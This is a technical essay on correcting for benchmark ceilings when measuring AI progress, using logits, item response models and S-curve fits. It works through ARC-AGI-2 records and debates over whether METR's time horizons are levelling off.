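An analyst judging the pace of progress on a benchmark with a ceiling needs a quantity that grows at a constant rate while the score follows a logistic curve. Several corrections produce such a quantity, but most require knowing the ceiling.

### Fitting only the low scores

An exponential fitted to percentage scores eventually passes 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* gives an example from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. An exponential fitted to five scores doubled every 237 days and reached 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, a similar curve was above the scores of all eight of the latest models. A run of errors in the same direction suggests that the curve has the wrong shape.

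Even steady progress produces a logistic curve on a test that stops at 100%, so the essay's conclusion that AI itself is on a slowing, logistic path doesn't follow.

The simplest correction is to stop the exponential fit once the score passes a chosen fraction of the ceiling. The next table assumes that the score starts at 1% of the ceiling and follows a logistic curve. The ceiling hardly affects the early doubling time, and the last column shows how far the doubling time between the first and last scores exceeds it.

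| Fit stops at | Doublings in the fit | Doubling time too long by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the ceiling | 3.3 | 4% |
| 20% | 4.3 | 7% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 17% |
| 90% | 6.5 | 51% |

A limit of 20% keeps the error small but often leaves very little data. Of the five ARC-AGI-2 scores listed earlier, only 3.0% and 16.0% are below 20%, so the fit uses just two points. The fit also can't measure current progress once the record has passed the limit.

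### The halving time of the error

Near the ceiling, it makes more sense to track the share of solvable items that the best model still gets wrong, L − y. If the score follows a logistic curve, this share shrinks at a relative rate of k · y/L, so its halving time is

ln 2 / (k · y/L)

On a logistic curve, the halving time of the gap between the score and the ceiling shortens as the score rises, while the doubling time of the score lengthens. The halving time is 10 times its final value when the score is at 10% of the ceiling, but only 1.25 times that value at 80%. Progress therefore falsely appears to accelerate when scores are low.

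On ARC-AGI-2, the successive halving times are 9.6, 6.5, 1.6 and 4.8 months. Much of the apparent speedup up to February 2026 comes from the formula. The last two figures are more comparable but depend heavily on the ceiling. If 5% of the puzzles were unsolvable, the last halving time would be 2.4 months instead of 4.8.

### The logit

The growth rate of the score is k(1 − y/L), and the error shrinks at a rate of k · y/L. These two rates always add up to k. The logit combines them in one quantity:

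logit = ln( y / (L − y) ) = k(t − t₀)

Under steady logistic progress, the logit is therefore a straight line in time with slope k. An analyst can fit this line by least squares, as with the logarithms of time horizons, and calculate the early doubling time as ln 2 / k.

With a ceiling of 100%, the logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so doubling the odds adds 0.69 units. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 units, the same as going from 98% to 99%.

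The logit is noisy at both ends. Its standard error on a test of n independent questions is roughly

1 / √( n p(1 − p) )

where p is the share solved. With 100 questions, that is 0.2 at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. Scores of 0% and 100% have no logit at all. Logistic regression on the numbers of right and wrong answers avoids both problems, because it gives extreme scores less weight and can use a score of zero.

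A small error in the ceiling also matters more for scores near the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 99.5% raises the logit of a 90% score by only 0.05, but that of a 99% score by 0.69. For the same reason, METR tried a ceiling of 99.5% for the success curves behind its time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) bases that figure on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once per 100 to 200 attempts.

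### Rescaling for a floor and a ceiling

If guessing earns marks or some items are faulty, the score needs rescaling before the analyst takes the logit. Epoch AI did this for WeirdML V2, using guessing rates and ceilings supplied with the benchmark:

rescaled score = max( 0, (raw score − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing) )

Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%. Rescaling scores to that range turns a raw score of 60% into 50% and a raw score of 88% into 90%. The logit of the rescaled score rises by 2.2 between the two. Without rescaling, the logit would rise by only 1.6, so the analyst would miss more than a quarter of the progress.

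Rescaling magnifies noise near the floor. In this example, a three-point error in the raw score becomes a 4.3-point error. The formula also sets every score below the guessing rate to zero but keeps lucky scores above it, so a group of very weak models looks slightly better than it is. A score above the assumed ceiling has no logit, which is a sign that the ceiling is wrong or that the model has memorised some of the answers.

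### Putting several benchmarks on one scale

None of these corrections works once the best models solve every item, because the results no longer show which of those models is better. Harder benchmarks can show this, and an item response model can combine their results with those from the old benchmarks. Item response models come from educational testing and estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

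Epoch AI built its maths index this way, in roughly these steps:

1. Collect the results of each AI model on each question. Many combinations can be missing.
2. Write the probability that AI model i answers question j correctly as σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where σ is the logistic function. Here θᵢ is the AI model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. The discrimination aⱼ controls how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if aⱼ is 1 and 95% of the time if aⱼ is 3.
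3. Search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the actual results most probable.
4. Penalise extreme values. A question that no model has solved fits the data better and better as its estimated difficulty rises, so without a penalty the estimate would go to infinity.
5. Fix the scale. As on the ECI, the zero is arbitrary. So is the unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the discriminations changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI gave one question of medium difficulty a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, then rescaled the results to make them comparable with the ECI.

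An example shows how this gets around a ceiling. Models A and B score 80% and 95% on an easy benchmark. Models B and C score 10% and 40% on a hard one. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, B is 1.56 units above A and C is 1.79 units above B. C is therefore 3.35 units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. On the easy benchmark C would score about 99%, which would hide most of its lead.

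The result depends on the new benchmark's discrimination. If it were 2 instead of 1, C would be only 0.90 units above B, and progress from B to C would look half as fast. Estimating the discrimination requires several models with scores on both benchmarks. For the statistical model behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues therefore left out AI models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Even so, their 1,324 scores covered only about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks.

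Their version treats a whole benchmark as one item with a percentage score. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score so low on them that the results are on the flat lower part of the curve.

A single scale also assumes that one number can describe an AI model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tested the assumption with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation in scores. One component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. The later figure is weak evidence because it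 comes from only four models. But if abilities are diverging, the trend in a combined index will depend more on which benchmarks it includes.

### ARC-AGI-2 on the logit scale

With a ceiling of 100%, the ARC-AGI-2 records have these logits:

| Month | Best score | Logit | Logit units a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | |
| July 2025 | 16.0% | −1.66 | 10.9 |
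| November 2025 | 45.1% | −0.20 | 4.4 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 7.6 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 1.9 |

The logit rose by about 7 units a year from May 2025 to February 2026, then by about 2 units a year from February to July 2026. The raw doubling times suggested a twentyfold slowdown, but the correction removes much of it, leaving a 3.6-fold slowdown on the logit scale.

A lower ceiling could explain some of the rest:

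| Assumed ceiling | Units a year to February 2026 | Units a year after February 2026 | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 97% | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 93% | 7.6 | 7.0 | 1.1 |

Assuming a ceiling of 93% would remove almost all of the slowdown, but it would also mean that nearly all the puzzles the best system still fails are impossible to get right. A single legitimate score above 93% would rule out that ceiling.

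Uneven difficulty is another possible explanation. The logit is a straight line only if the items have similar difficulties or a suitable spread of them. Imagine a benchmark in which 90% of the items have difficulty 0 and 10% have difficulty 4, all with a discrimination of 2. If ability rises by one unit a year, the results are:

| Ability | Score | Gain in logit over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | |
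| 1 | 79.3% | 1.54 |
| 2 | 88.6% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 91.0% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 1.48 |

Ability improves at a constant rate, but the logit of the total score almost stops rising when the score is around 90%, after models have solved the easy puzzles and before they can solve the hard ones. It then rises faster again. An item response model fitted to the individual puzzles would account for this, which the logit of the total score can't do.

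The remaining slowdown could also be real. Companies may have put less effort into these puzzles once the best score was above 80%, or the methods behind the earlier gains may have stopped helping. Five record scores are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Instead of assuming a ceiling, an analyst can estimate it along with k and t₀ by fitting the full logistic curve. This rarely works before the inflection point. When the score is far below the ceiling, the curve is approximately

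y ≈ L · exp(−k t₀) · exp(k t)

The early data determine k and the product L · exp(−k t₀), but not L and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged.

The next table compares two logistic curves and an exponential, all with an early doubling time of four months. Times are measured from the first logistic curve's inflection point.

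| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months before | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 12 months before | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 months before | 33 | 40 | 50 |
| At inflection | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 12 months after | 89 | 160 | 800 |

A year before the inflection point, the three curves differ by about 12% at most. METR's horizon estimates have errors of roughly half a doubling, or about 40%, which is too large to distinguish these curves at that stage. Two years later, the exponential is nine times as high as the lower logistic curve.

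In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) measured this uncertainty by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. METR's horizons are much less accurate than that, so a ceiling fitted to them would be much less reliable, even after the inflection point.

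Fitting programs also usually place the ceiling too low, and noisier data make this bias worse, according to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007). Modis compensates by trying several weightings of the data and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

These error estimates assume that the true curve is logistic. Other S-shaped curves can start the same way but then diverge. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares five growth curves with the same starting value and initial slope but different forms of slowdown. Four of them level off, at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, and the fifth never does. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) similarly concludes from time-series data that S-curve forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

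Krakauer fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the record scores on five benchmarks. The last two are both S-shaped, but the logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling and the Gompertz curve at about 37%. The next table gives the AIC for each curve, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Ceiling of the best S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
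| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | line preferred |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | line preferred |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

Most of these differences are too small to show which curve fits best. Both S-curves have four parameters, which is a lot for seven to ten records. On MMLU, the standard small-sample correction to AIC would reverse the ranking and put the line well ahead. An S-curve has a large advantage only on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic and Gompertz curves are practically tied.

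The fitted ceilings are also unconvincing. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104%, which is impossible, and the one for GPQA Diamond is 92%, which is below the best score of about 94% reached by March 2026. When a benchmark has a known number of valid items, fixing the ceiling at that number is better than estimating it from the scores.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's horizons

If time horizons levelled off, the cause would have to be a slowdown in AI progress or a shortage of long tasks. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support such a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR's researchers had tried a similar fit and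 found an inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison gives the logistic curve an advantage, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The logistic curve also has three parameters instead of two, and both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves.

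**Two technologies.** Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a plateau. They suggest that progress came first from better base models and then from training models to reason, and that each technology follows its own S-curve. For a reasoning model, the horizon is

h(t) = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

where B is the base capability, R is the reasoning capability, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. Because the two multiply, rapid progress in reasoning can keep the total growing after base models have levelled off. The researchers prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves first grows exponentially, then grows at a gradually falling rate, and finally levels off after the last inflection point. Sustaining exponential growth would require new breakthroughs.

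Their fit puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's mean squared error is 203.69, compared with 2,874.67 when both components are exponential and 511.80 when both are flexible curves.

These figures don't show that S-curves describe AI better, because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-technology models to the results on individual tasks but judged them by their errors in minutes. The model with two exponential components is more flexible than METR's single exponential, yet its error is more than eight times as large. A more flexible curve can't fit worse unless it was fitted to minimize something other than the error being compared.

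The simple logistic curve soon failed. A curve with an inflection point on 6 June 2025 fits METR's old horizons best if its ceiling is roughly 210 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same task set, above that ceiling. METR had published that figure before the date on the preprint. That result alone could have been luck, because the estimate was imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an upper limit 4.4 times as high as the estimate.

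Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a horizon of about 12 hours on the new task set in February 2026. The new tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the fitted ceiling by the same amount gives 5.4 hours, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon. Only METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is below this adjusted ceiling. The horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and the week-long tasks reported in November leave little doubt that the fitted ceiling was too low, which is the error Modis warns about.

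The two-technology model predicted a later plateau. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. That exponential starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes and doubles every seven months, so it reaches about five hours by then. Opus 4.6 passed that level five months earlier.

The seven-month exponential did no better than the simple logistic curve in the short run. Both predict a horizon of about three hours for February 2026. METR's faster trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, would raise GPT-5's horizon from 214 minutes to about nine hours by then, which is much closer to the measured 12 hours. The later results therefore refute both an early plateau and the slower exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising.

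Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one. They acknowledge that their comparison of errors isn't fair, that nobody has validated the assumption that the two technologies multiply, and that factors besides base models and reasoning matter. They think experts would have to judge whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, because it can't be determined from the curve.

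The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential must end, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. It compares the Wharton team's forecast with official forecasts of solar power that repeatedly and wrongly predicted that growth would level off. For a process that nobody understands, it suggests Lindy's law, which says to expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, this gives seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

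Lindy's law is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but its forecast depends largely on which starting date you choose for the trend. If the trend began with the acceleration of 2024, the law gives a 50% chance that it ends within two years.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's task results with an item response model and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line (which means the time horizon grows exponentially), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. The data ran up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. All four had the same Brier score (the average squared error of their predicted success rates), 0.067. Their scores for predicting held-out results were also close.

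In these forecasts, the curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually pass any threshold. Moss concludes that the forecast depends largely on which shape the forecaster considered plausible beforehand.

In the argument over Ge and colleagues' paper, a good fit to an S-curve is weak evidence for a plateau, because curves that never level off fit just as well. But the failure of a three-and-a-half-hour ceiling doesn't rule out a much higher one. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves can't settle whether there is a ceiling, since none of the eight levels off at one.

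### Telling a ceiling from a real slowdown

When the best score on a benchmark flattens, an analyst can check four things. ARC-AGI-2 shows what each can contribute.

1. **Examine the unsolved items.** People with the right skills should attempt every item that the leading models fail, and check the answer key. If the items are faulty, lower the ceiling. If they are valid but much harder than the rest, expect the score to pause even under steady progress. On ARC-AGI-2, about 14 in 15 of the remaining failures would have to come from faulty puzzles for the ceiling to explain the whole slowdown.

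2. **Look at harder benchmarks over the same dates.** A ceiling affects one benchmark, while a general slowdown should also appear on tests where scores are still far from the top. The ECI record kept pace with its trend from February to June 2026, which is evidence against a general slowdown, although progress on visual puzzles in particular may have slowed. The comparison works best when the same AI models took both tests with similar spending limits.

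3. **Recalculate with error rates and logits.** Use the halving time of the error near the top and the logit across the whole range, and repeat both for every plausible ceiling. If the slowdown disappears under a ceiling that the item check supports, there is no need for another explanation. For ARC-AGI-2, ceilings between 95% and 100% leave a slowdown by a factor of 2 to 3.6.

4. **Forecast scores that were not in the fit.** Fit the logit line to the data before the suspected slowdown and calculate a prediction interval for later scores. A line through the four ARC-AGI-2 records up to February predicts 98.7% for July, with a 95% interval from 76% to over 99.9%. The actual score of 92.5% is well inside it. The pace fell by a factor of 3.6 on the logit scale, but with so few records, that is still compatible with steady progress.

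The evidence for a real slowdown is strong when the remaining items are valid, harder benchmarks flatten at the same time, and several new models in a row fall below the forecast. If only the old benchmark has flattened, it is better to test the newest models and some of the older ones on a harder benchmark.
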